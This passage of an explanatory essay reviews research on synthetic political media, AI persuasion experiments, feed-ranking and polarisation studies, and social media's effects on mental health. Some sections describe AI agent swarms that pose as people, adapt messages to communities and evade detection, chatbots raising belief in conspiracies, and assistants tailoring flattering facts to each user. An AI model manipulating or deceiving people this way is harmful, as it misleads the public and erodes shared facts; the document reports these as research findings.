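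Some of the difference is probably due to polish, since the real answers were transcripts of people speaking under pressure on television. More worryingly, participants judged about half of the invented answers to differ in content from the real ones, and this had little effect on how authentic they seemed. An invented answer could therefore mislead readers about what a politician stands for. The study did not test whether the answers changed anyone's own opinion.

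The clearest recent example of a whole network is on German-language YouTube, where CeMAS, a German organisation that monitors disinformation, found 47 channels in July 2026 on which AI-generated presenters discussed politics. Frühwirth (2026), in *This Expert Does Not Exist*, analysed 38 of them and concluded that such channels could survive on YouTube for months. Most of the videos were about international affairs, such as the wars in Iran and Ukraine. Wannenmacher (2026), in *Diese Expert:innen gibt es nicht* ("These experts don't exist"), reports that 795 of the 1,876 videos covered German politics. Those videos often described a country in unstoppable crisis, a failing government and the rise of the far-right AfD party.

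Some of the videos contained no false statements. Much of the deception was in the apparent number of speakers, because viewers who watched several channels would seem to hear many experts independently reach similar conclusions. The channels shared avatars and design mistakes, and many had registered at around the same time, so they were very likely coordinated. One video about how the clips were made showed menus and a keyboard in Cyrillic, which suggests that Russian speakers were involved, but not that a government was. The operators may simply have wanted to make money.

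The German videos had about 7.55 million views in total, or roughly 4,000 each. Three fake videos of the 2025 fighting between Israel and Iran had more than 100 million. Frühwirth found signs that the German videos had reached real users, but views and comments don't show that anyone changed their mind.

### Networks that could adapt

Schroeder and colleagues worry about something more capable than the German channels. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adjust to people's reactions. The agents need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. Such a swarm could join a community, learn its slang, test thousands of messages and keep the ones that work.

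The German network had many presenters and a common message, but its repeated avatars and mistakes made it easier to detect. Nobody has shown that it adjusted to its audience. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper on Africa that examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched". AI has already increased the output of simpler propaganda operations. The state-backed website DC Weekly published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI tools, according to a 2025 paper also titled *Generative Propaganda* but separate from the study of India and Taiwan.

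Schroeder and colleagues present the harms to democracy as conditional. They acknowledge that in Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that relying on human workers limited how fast the campaign could post and how much it could experiment, and that AI would remove those limits. But faster posting wouldn't help much if the posts still reached the same 1 per cent. An AI swarm would have to get into communities that the Russian accounts never reached, which is possible but has not been demonstrated on a large scale.

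### Persuading individuals and changing public opinion

There is now strong evidence that AI can persuade people one at a time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had text conversations with either an AI system or a human, without being told which. In the political experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a chat that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people raised agreement by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. Of those who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human.

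AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters.

This is a problem for anyone running synthetic people, because an account that instantly replies with 300 words will not pass for someone typing on a lunch break. Participants found the slower AI more human but less persuasive. A disguised account may therefore have to give up its advantage over the best human debaters, but it would still match them, and one operator could run thousands of such accounts.

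AI may be somewhat more persuasive when it poses as a person. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (2026) describes an experiment that labelled the same chatbot "AI" for some people and "human" for others, and concludes that chatbots persuade people despite being perceived as AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) reports that people are less easily persuaded by a chatbot they consider politically biased. An invented neighbour might avoid both problems. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Danaher is at least partly right, since AI can persuade people without pretending to be a person.

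AI can persuade people of false claims too. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, though a later correction reversed the increase. When participants wrote mock social media posts, arguments against the conspiracy greatly improved the posts, while arguments for it had little effect. If people behave the same way outside the experiment, they may not pass on many of the false claims a chatbot persuades them of.

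None of this shows that public opinion has changed, which would require many people to have these conversations and remain persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again after five to ten months and found that AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Suppose a campaign got 1 per cent of a country's 50 million voters to have one such conversation. The average opinion of all voters would move by 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points several months later. Even that small shift would require half a million people to chat about policy for 14 minutes, probably unpaid. Repeated conversations might have a more lasting effect, but the researchers did not test them.

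Simon has argued that people's attention is limited, and *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) extends that argument to chatbots. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, persuading 8,400 voters would cost between about $400,000 and $630,000 with AI and $840,000 without it. The saving is real but not enough to transform politics by itself.

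There is even less evidence about fake majorities. None of these studies measured what real people thought the public believed after invented participants joined a discussion. Researchers could test this fairly easily, and telling everyone the truth afterwards would avoid some of the objections to the Zurich study.

### Different true facts for each person

Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week without any campaign paying to reach them, and some of them ask about politics. If each person gets a different answer, as Bergstrom and Ogbunu fear, people could lose their common reference points even if nobody has lied to them.

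Suppose there are 20 true and relevant facts about the mayor's record. If the local newspaper prints five of them, any two of its readers can discuss the same five. Suppose instead that each resident asks a personal assistant, which picks five of the 20 at random. Two residents will have an average of 1.25 facts in common, and about one pair in five will have none. If the assistant picks from ten flattering facts for the mayor's supporters and from ten unflattering ones for opponents, the two groups will have no facts in common, although a fact-checker would find no errors in what either was told.

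Schroeder and colleagues also warn of "segmented realities", but they mean misleading material that an operator designs for each community. In the example of the mayor, nobody has to intend any harm, because a company could produce the same result just by giving customers answers they like.

Researchers have mostly studied whether tailored messages are more persuasive, and their results conflict. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) found that ChatGPT could write effective messages tailored to people's personalities, politics and moral values. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) found that a model with personal information about its opponents had an advantage over human debaters, but some estimates were very imprecise. When the researchers counted only humans arguing for what they believed, the model's advantage in the odds of raising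 agreement could plausibly have been between 6 and 367 per cent.

In a much larger British study, which Simon summarises, more than 42,000 people discussed politics with 19 language models. Models that packed in more facts were more persuasive, but tailoring answers to people's attitudes and demographics added little. This makes irresistible custom-made propaganda look less likely. People could still lose common reference points, however, if tailoring leaves them with different sets of facts, even if it doesn't persuade anyone.

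Hackenburg and colleagues cite another 2026 study, which found that chatbots increased political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. But two people can both become better informed without learning any of the same things. To measure shared knowledge, researchers would need to ask pairs of strangers what they know about an event, count the facts they have in common, and compare pairs who used personal assistants with pairs who read the same newspaper. The result could even favour the assistants, because a few companies answer questions for a very large number of people. If their models give everyone much the same summary, neighbours who used to read different newspapers could end up with more facts in common.

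## Political polarisation: what social media did and what synthetic media could add

People can agree on the facts and still detest each other's party. Political scientists call this dislike and distrust affective polarisation, and distinguish it from issue polarisation, which is disagreement about policy. They often measure affective polarisation by asking people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60 points.

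Such hostility could lead people to reject a court or a newspaper because their opponents trust it, though the evidence is mixed. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) cite some research that links affective polarisation to weaker support for democratic institutions and other studies that found little connection.

People who expect synthetic media to do more harm than social media often assume that social media made political hostility worse. Researchers have tested this assumption by changing what people see in their feeds and by paying people to leave the platforms.

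### Changing what people see

Platforms rank posts by how likely each user is to click, comment or keep watching. Moralising posts and attacks on the other side tend to get more of these reactions, so this ranking should show people more of those posts.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months around the 2020 US election. On Facebook, this cut uncivil content by almost half but raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). Polarisation did not change significantly. A companion study that removed reshared posts also found no significant change, although people saw much less political news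 (Princeton SPIA, 2023, describes both studies).

Turning off a ranking system may not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching between ranked and chronological feeds in the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between them. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no detectable effect on people's opinions. Switching from chronological to ranked moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed also began following more conservative activists, whose posts they would have kept seeing if they had later switched back.

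Neither switch changed affective polarisation. But 25 per cent of the people assigned to switch to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological one. This is arguably more worrying for shared reality than a rise in affective polarisation would be, because a criminal investigation is one of the ways a society establishes what happened. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, so the parties' supporters may have moved further apart in opinion without disliking each other more. The result comes from about 1,200 people who had already chosen a chronological feed, which most X users had not.

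Another theory is that social media polarises people by filling their feeds with like-minded users, who can push one another towards more extreme views. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (2023), found that like-minded sources supplied most of what Facebook users saw. When the researchers cut this material by about a third for three months, affective polarisation did not measurably change. Much of what replaced it came from sources that leaned neither way, so the experiment provides little evidence about replacing like-minded sources with opposing ones. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) likewise reports no detectable effect on polarisation from removing political ads for six weeks. Campaigns had aimed most of the presidential ads at their own supporters.

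Seeing more of the other side may not help if people mostly see its angriest members. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) note that earlier experiments had found that contact with opposing views could either reduce or increase polarisation. Their own experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, varied exposure to hostility instead. For ten days in the summer of 2024, they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X users' feeds. They deleted nothing, and one of the researchers told Northeastern University that users could not tell anything had changed.

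People who saw more hostile posts felt about two points colder towards the opposing party, and people who saw fewer felt about two points warmer. The researchers compared this to about three years of change in the United States, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. The posts could come from either side, so allies who insulted the other party may have contributed as much as opponents did.

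Stray and colleagues ran a much longer test, from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension gave users of Facebook, Reddit and X either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives. On average, the alternatives narrowed the thermometer gap by 1.5 points. Two had significant effects individually. One promoted constructive posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. Promoting constructive posts without demoting hostile ones had no significant effect.

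The extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a platform that made the same changes everywhere might achieve more. But polarisation was one of ten main outcomes, and a change with no effect would pass the usual significance test on any one of them about one time in 20, so the result could be due to chance. Support for partisan violence did not change.

### Leaving the platform

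A feed experiment can miss harm that comes from the platform as a whole. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid some Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections. Issue polarisation fell by 0.10 standard deviations and affective polarisation by 0.06, though the second drop could have been chance.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues repeated the test on a far larger scale in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024). They offered one group $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the presidential election, and a comparison group $25 to stay off for only the first week.

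| What changed | Participants | Duration | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram (Guess and colleagues) | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | No significant change |
| No reshared posts on Facebook | About 23,000 | 3 months | No change found |
| A third less like-minded content on Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | No measurable change |
| No political ads on Facebook or Instagram | 36,906 and 25,925 | 6 weeks | No detectable change |
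| Ranked feed on or off on X (Gauthier and colleagues) | 4,965 | 7 weeks | No significant change in affective polarisation |
| Hostile posts moved up or down on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 1,256 | 10 days | About 2 points colder or warmer towards the other party |
| Five alternative feeds on three platforms (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | 6 months | Affective: down 0.027 SD |
| Leaving Facebook, 2018 | 2,897 | 4 weeks | Affective: down 0.06 SD, not significant |
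| Leaving Facebook, 2020 (Allcott and colleagues) | 19,857 | 5 weeks longer than the comparison group | Affective: down 0.031 SD, not significant |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 (Allcott and colleagues) | 15,585 | 5 weeks longer than the comparison group | Affective: down 0.030 SD, not significant |

The results conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Stray and colleagues present a 0.027 SD fall in polarisation as evidence that feeds can reduce it, while Allcott and colleagues describe falls of 0.031 and 0.030 SD as close to zero. Much of this difference arises because Allcott and colleagues tested many outcomes and so set a stricter standard for statistical significance. Without it, their Facebook estimate would just have counted as significant. The two groups combined different survey questions, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but both sets of results are consistent with a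 small effect of around 0.03 SD.

An effect of that size would matter little to most individuals. If a country's scores follow a bell curve and everyone's falls by 0.03 SD, the share of people scoring more than one SD above the original average drops from 15.9 to 15.2 per cent. In a country of 100 million adults, that is about 700,000 fewer people. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has risen by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, or nearly 0.9 SD by 2020. The fall they measured among people who left Facebook would reverse about a year and a half of that rise.

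Leaving Facebook also had mixed effects on what people knew. Those who left became worse at telling recent news events from invented ones, by about 0.10 standard deviations. They may have become better at rejecting false claims, such as that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots, but this result did not meet the researchers' threshold for significance. Their confidence in the fairness of the election barely changed.

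Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, helped run the 2020 studies. Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, whom the project asked to evaluate the collaboration, called the research rigorous but said that Meta set the agenda in ways that limited the academics' independence. The experiments on X and with the browser extension did not need a platform's cooperation, and their effects on affective polarisation were also small or undetectable.

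### Effects that experiments on individuals would miss

If social media has changed politics for everyone, including people who have never had an account, comparing users with people who quit will not detect the change. When someone deletes Facebook five weeks before an election, their relatives still repeat what they saw there, journalists still report on it, and candidates may still insult one another because insults do well online.

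Felton (2026), writing about teenagers' mental health in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives three reasons why the usual trials don't test what critics of social media claim. The reasons apply at least as well to polarisation. The trials study people who quit, while the critics are concerned with what happens when people join. They last weeks, although people use social media for years. Above all, they change one person's behaviour and leave everyone else's as it was. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with vaccines, because a person's risk of infection depends partly on how many other people are vaccinated.

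The X experiment supports the first point, since joining the ranked feed changed opinions but leaving it did not. Stray and colleagues make a version of the third point when they say they expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their extension did, because less hostile users would share less hostile posts, and politicians and other popular accounts would have less reason to write hostile ones.

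But showing that an experiment could miss an effect does not show that the effect exists. Suppose social media has widened the average thermometer gap by 1 point through each person's own feed and by 10 more points through its influence on politics generally. Now suppose it has added only the 1 point. An experiment that removes people from their feeds would find a change of about 1 point in both cases, so its result gives no reason to prefer either explanation. The wider influence could even have narrowed the gap, for example if politicians now respond to complaints they used to ignore. Felton offers the argument only as a reply to people who cite small experimental effects against the idea that social media caused the decline in teenagers' mental health, not as proof that it did.

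Felton suggests assigning whole groups, such as schools, to different conditions, and thinks the same method could help researchers study generative AI. It would be difficult to use for national politics, because nobody can cut half a country's towns off from a presidential campaign. *Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes plans for more than 8,000 people in 23 countries to cut their use for two weeks. The experiment, now under way, will show whether the American results hold elsewhere, but it will not solve this problem because it also changes the habits of individuals rather than whole groups.

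### Countries where polarisation fell

Comparing countries can capture social media's effects on a whole society, including politicians, journalists and people who don't use the platforms. If social media reliably made people hate their political opponents, affective polarisation should have risen wherever social media spread.

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared 12 wealthy democracies over four decades in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*. Internet use grew in all 12, but polarisation rose in only six. The United States had the largest increase. According to Bownds (2022), in *Increases and decreases in affective polarization over the past 40 years*, polarisation rose less in Canada, Denmark, France, New Zealand and Switzerland, and fell in Australia, Britain, Germany, Japan, Norway and Sweden.

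An earlier version of the study, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020), covered nine countries and concluded that the pattern fitted causes more specific to the United States, such as growing racial divisions and partisan cable news. In the later version, polarisation was most closely associated with trends in the non-white share of the population and in the polarisation of political elites.

This weakens Harari's argument that technology must be to blame for a breakdown that four democracies share. Two of his four, the United States and France, are among the 12 countries, and polarisation rose in both. But his list leaves out all the countries that don't have the problem.

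The comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that social media has the same large effect wherever people use it, but it does not rule out an effect. Social media might have raised polarisation everywhere while something stronger lowered it in Britain and Japan. Much of the 40-year period also came before Facebook, and a trend over the whole period can hide a recent reversal. The surveys measured feelings about parties, so they could miss hostility along other lines, such as the British split over leaving the European Union.

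### Outrage with a larger supply

None of the experiments in the table varied how much synthetic media people saw, and all ended before OpenAI released the Sora app in autumn 2025. The deepfake experiments with Elizabeth Warren's invented scandal and John Carter's false confession each measured opinions of one politician, not feelings towards the other party's supporters. Anything synthetic media might add to affective polarisation therefore has to be inferred from how feeds work.

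The most obvious thing synthetic media could add is a larger supply of provocative posts. With a video generator, people who want to provoke anger don't have to wait for something outrageous to happen, and can make as many versions as they like. If the power of posts to provoke a reaction follows a bell curve and a ranking system picks the strongest, the most provocative of 100 posts will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, the most provocative of 1,000 about 3.2, and of 10,000 about 3.9. Each tenfold increase in supply raises the maximum by less than the one before. The increase depends on ranking, because in a feed that picked posts at random, a larger supply would not make the average post more provocative.

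This calculation assumes that synthetic posts vary as much as human ones and that people react to them in the same way. Viewers who recognise a clip as fake may scroll past it, or they may still react strongly, as viewers of the fake Nancy Pelosi speech did. That example complicates the prediction because the fake did most damage among Pelosi's own supporters. If Democrats feel colder towards a leading Democrat while Republicans' opinions hardly move, the gap on the thermometer may narrow even though the fake has harmed the politician.

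Synthetic posts that show opponents as cruel or stupid would be more likely to increase hostility, since they resemble the posts that Piccardi and colleagues moved up and down in X feeds. But that experiment used posts already on X, and most people probably saw plenty of insults before AI. It is unknown whether more or better-made posts would make people much angrier.

### Different footage for each side

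Suppose the police clear a protest. A propagandist could send one group a clip of protesters beating an officer and another group a clip of officers beating a protester. Selective editing can do this only if both beatings happened and were filmed. AI can fabricate both clips and caption each one in its audience's slang.

The experiments on like-minded content and political ads give some reason to doubt that this would increase affective polarisation by much. Cutting people's like-minded content by a third had no measurable effect, nor did removing political ads, which campaigns had mostly aimed at their own side. But the effect of removing content may be a poor guide to the effect of adding more, as it was on X. The two groups would also hold different beliefs about what the police did, even if their measured affective polarisation stayed the same.

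Of the ways synthetic media could add to polarisation, disagreement about which footage is real is the most attributable to the technology, because plausible forgeries give people a reason to dismiss genuine clips. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, politicians who blamed a true report on opponents gained more support in their own party than in the opposing one. If that difference was not due to chance, a single false denial moved the two parties' opinions of the politician about 0.11 standard deviations further apart. This is larger than the effect of leaving Facebook, but the experiments measured opinions of a single politician immediately after the denial, mostly in response to a text report.

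Such disputes could also make people dislike those on the other side. Voters who are sure that a bribery video is genuine may decide that anyone who calls it fake is dishonest, and voters who are sure it is fake may think those who believe it are fools. Researchers could test this by showing partisans a genuine clip, truthfully telling half of them that many opponents consider it a deepfake, and then asking all of them to rate the other party. They could reuse a question from Allcott and colleagues, who asked people how smart they thought each party's members were.

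Measuring the effect of synthetic media in real feeds would be harder. A browser extension like the one Stray and colleagues built could remove AI-generated posts from some people's feeds for six months and leave them in others', but only if it could identify those posts. Current detectors miss many new fakes and flag some genuine clips, so the experiment would partly measure the effect of removing real footage.

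### Why the harms partly multiply

Most synthetic political media reaches strangers through the same ranked feeds that carried human-made propaganda. Suppose a hostile clip gets 1,000 views from its maker's followers, and a ranking system that favours hostility raises that to 5,000. Suppose also that AI lets the maker produce three clips in the time one used to take. The two extra clips would add 2,000 views without the ranking system and 10,000 with it.

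Of the 14,000 views added to the original 1,000, ranking alone would have produced 4,000 and AI alone 2,000. The other 8,000 required both, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two technologies. Blaming AI for every view of a synthetic clip counts all 8,000, as does blaming the platform for every view in a feed, so adding the two estimates counts them twice.

Ranking can also remove some of the protection that a known source provides. Gauthier and colleagues found that news organisations supplied 27 per cent of posts in X's chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 22 to 27 per cent. The ranked feed also included accounts that users did not follow. People who see a clip there are therefore less likely to have a newsroom vouching for it or to know anything about the account that posted it. Facebook's ranking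 in 2020 instead showed users less from untrustworthy sources, so the effect depends on what a platform designs its ranking to promote.

The harms multiply only in part. Some fakes reach people without a social media feed, such as the phone calls to New Hampshire voters that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice. People also have limited time, so a synthetic clip often takes the place of something else. If a user sees 100 posts a day and 20 are already hostile, replacing ten of the hostile posts with AI versions still leaves 20. The three clips in the example would then add fewer than 10,000 hostile views overall, because some of their viewers would otherwise have watched another hostile clip.

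Where the harms multiply, reducing either cause also reduces the damage done by the other. If the platform changed its ranking so that hostile clips got twice their natural audience instead of five times, the three clips would get 6,000 views instead of 15,000, without anyone having to work out which were synthetic.

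## Mental health: social media and artificial company

Haidt and Schmidt predicted that AI would make social media worse for children as well as for politics. That prediction depends on what social media has already done to young people, and researchers disagree about this at least as much as about polarisation. Most of the alleged damage has little to do with shared reality, since someone who feels ugly after an hour on Instagram may still know what is going on in the world. But anyone who claims synthetic media will do more harm than social media did needs to know how much harm social media did.

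### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before opening to the public in September 2006. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, treated this expansion as a natural experiment. They combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with 17 rounds of a national survey of student health. They compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that gained Facebook with the change over the same period at colleges where access stayed the same. If the colleges would otherwise have followed similar trends, the difference between these changes is Facebook's effect.

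Facebook's arrival at colleges worsened an index of students' poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The share of students with depression rose from 25 per cent to about 27 per cent. The average effect on mental health was about 22 per cent as large as that of losing a job.

The harm most likely came from students comparing themselves with their peers. It was greater for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority, all of whom had more reason to feel left out. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their use of other drugs, which fits what people posted at the time. Braghieri and colleagues found no significant evidence that the harm came from disruptive internet use.

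Facebook reached whole colleges at once, so the study captures some of the group effects that Felton says ordinary trials miss. For example, a student without an account could still feel worse because everyone else was on Facebook. Even so, the average effect was modest, though it seemed to grow over the first few years. But Facebook had no news feed then, and the students were older than the teenagers people now worry about most. Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could account for about 24 per cent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades, but they say this estimate relies on relatively strong assumptions.

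### How people feel after leaving

Participants in the 2020 deactivation experiment that found little effect on polarisation also reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports small improvements among those who left either platform. The table compares these with other results. The studies asked different questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

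| Change | Effect on mental health or mood |
|---|---|
| Facebook's arrival at colleges, 2004–06 (Braghieri and colleagues) | 0.085 SD worse |
| Leaving Facebook for four weeks, 2018 | 0.09 SD better |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 (Allcott and colleagues) | 0.060 SD better |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 (Allcott and colleagues) | 0.041 SD better |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020, women aged 18 to 24 | 0.111 SD better |
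| Average psychological treatment, such as therapy or mindfulness | 0.27 SD better |
| Americans aged 18 to 24, change from 2008 to 2022 | 0.37 SD worse |

Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of emotional wellbeing. The average effect across both platforms and all three feelings was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they were happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

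The result for young women on Instagram fits a common fear, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the differences between the age and gender groups could have been due to chance. The average Instagram effect was also not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested. The Facebook effect remained significant after that correction, and seemed to come mainly from people over 35.

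People who quit mostly moved to other apps. Those who left Facebook spent 37 fewer minutes a day on it but only 9 fewer on their phones overall, while those who left Instagram did not measurably reduce their phone use. The experiment therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with a mixture of TikTok, YouTube, web browsing and other activities, and can't show how people would have felt with less screen time. The sample was also unusual, because fewer than 1 per cent of the people who saw an invitation took part, and all were adults.

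### Haidt, Odgers and the decline among teenagers

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that smartphones and social media replaced a childhood of play and face-to-face friendship, and that this caused much of the rise in teenage anxiety, depression and self-harm since the early 2010s. He considers the timing important evidence, because similar trends appeared in several countries as smartphones spread. He also cites experiments in which people cut their social media use, and correlations between use and poor mental health, which are strongest among girls who use social media heavily. He thinks the harm is partly collective, because a girl who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online. She may feel no better, even if the whole group would be happier without the apps.

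Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, criticised the book in *Nature* that year. She argued that researchers had spent years looking for large effects and found associations that were small, mixed or absent. She thought studies that followed young people over time suggested that teenagers with existing problems used social media more or differently, not that social media caused the problems. She also pointed to other possible causes in the United States, including economic hardship, the opioid crisis and gun violence. Haidt replied that American problems could not explain why teenagers in other countries had become unhappier at the same time.

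They also disagree about what the experiments show. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined the results of 27 experiments in 2024 and found an average effect close to zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short trials, in which people may miss their phones, with longer ones that tended to show a benefit.

A newer, decade-long Australian study found that heavier social media use between the ages of 12 and 18 was followed a year later by "small but noticeable" increases in mental health problems, especially in early adolescence, according to Xinhua's *Study in Australia links heavy social media use*. Haidt's account predicts that order, while the small size of the increases is closer to what Odgers would expect. The order doesn't prove that social media caused the problems, because trouble at home could lead a teenager to spend more time online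 and also make them depressed later. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results differed from their experimental results in unpredictable directions.

By late 2026, there was good evidence that social media worsens some people's mood. The claim that it caused most of the decline in teenagers' mental health remained unproven, and depends heavily on collective effects that nobody has measured in teenagers.

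### Australia's age limit

Australia could provide that measurement. Since 10 December 2025, large platforms there have had to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. If Haidt is right about collective harm, removing a whole age group from the platforms should help more than paying individuals to quit.

So far, most under-16s in Australia still use the social media platforms restricted by the ban. eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the government's official evaluation, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before or around the time the law took effect and again about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share using one, with or without their own account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Half of those who still had accounts said the platform had not yet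 asked them to confirm their age. A separate study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85 per cent of under-16s were still using restricted platforms (Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026)).

Most children in the official survey reported little or no change in their wellbeing. This is not evidence that social media was harmless, because only roughly one in ten children lost their accounts. If each of them gained 0.1 SD in wellbeing, the average for all children would rise by only 0.01 SD, far too little for a survey of this size to detect. The eSafety Commissioner says it is too early to judge the policy, because the conditions it needs to work are not yet in place. Reports of cyberbullying and image-based abuse had not clearly fallen after six months, according to Michael West Media's *‘A bit messy’* (2026).

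An early change in children's beliefs is relevant to the collective argument. The share who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent. If these shares keep falling, children may find it easier to stay off the platforms. Later surveys could show whether they feel better as a result, but without a comparison country it will be hard to separate the law's effects from those of other changes over the same period.

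### What courts have found

American courts have been more willing than researchers to conclude that social media harmed young people. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers argued that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay had made the apps addictive. Meta and Google pointed to medical records of abuse at home and said that her therapist had never recorded social media as a cause of her problems. The jury had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her problems and whether the platforms' defective design had directly caused her distress, but not whether the companies had created her problems (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose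 Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July.

A New Mexico judge went further in August, finding that the state had a teenage mental health crisis and that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" (Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million, including $420 million for treatment services (Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026)). Meta has said it will appeal that decision too.

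Both findings are compatible with the small average effects in the experiments, because a platform can seriously harm one vulnerable user while barely affecting most others, and can contribute to a crisis without causing most of it. A jury deciding one person's case is also answering a different question from a researcher studying why depression rose across a country. The trials did reveal internal documents that researchers would not otherwise have seen, including a Meta memo about winning teenagers by recruiting them as "tweens". The memo is evidence of what the company wanted, but it doesn't establish what effect the product had.

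Most of the other large cases have ended without a finding. In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). In early November, Snap settled with two teenagers whose trial was about to begin. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) quotes the law professor Gregory Dickinson, who thinks the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but don't trust juries to accept them. Settlements are not admissions of liability, so they provide almost no evidence about whether social media caused the alleged harm.

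### Invented bodies and lives

Synthetic media could harm people's mental health by surrounding them with invented people who look and live better than they do. In Georgia Tech's *When AI Blurs Reality*, the computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury warns that very realistic AI content could fuel anxiety and worsen problems with body image and self-comparison. This is a prediction, but studies of edited photographs give it some support.

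Mariska Kleemans and colleagues showed 144 Dutch girls aged 14 to 18 either ordinary Instagram selfies or versions the researchers had edited by hand to slim the bodies and smooth the skin. In their 2018 article *Picture Perfect*, they report that the edited pictures made girls less satisfied with their own bodies, mainly those who tended to compare themselves with others. The girls noticed filters but were poor at spotting reshaped bodies. The experiment measured only the immediate effect. AI makes such pictures cheaper to produce and can invent the whole person, but girls could already see plenty of retouched pictures before AI.

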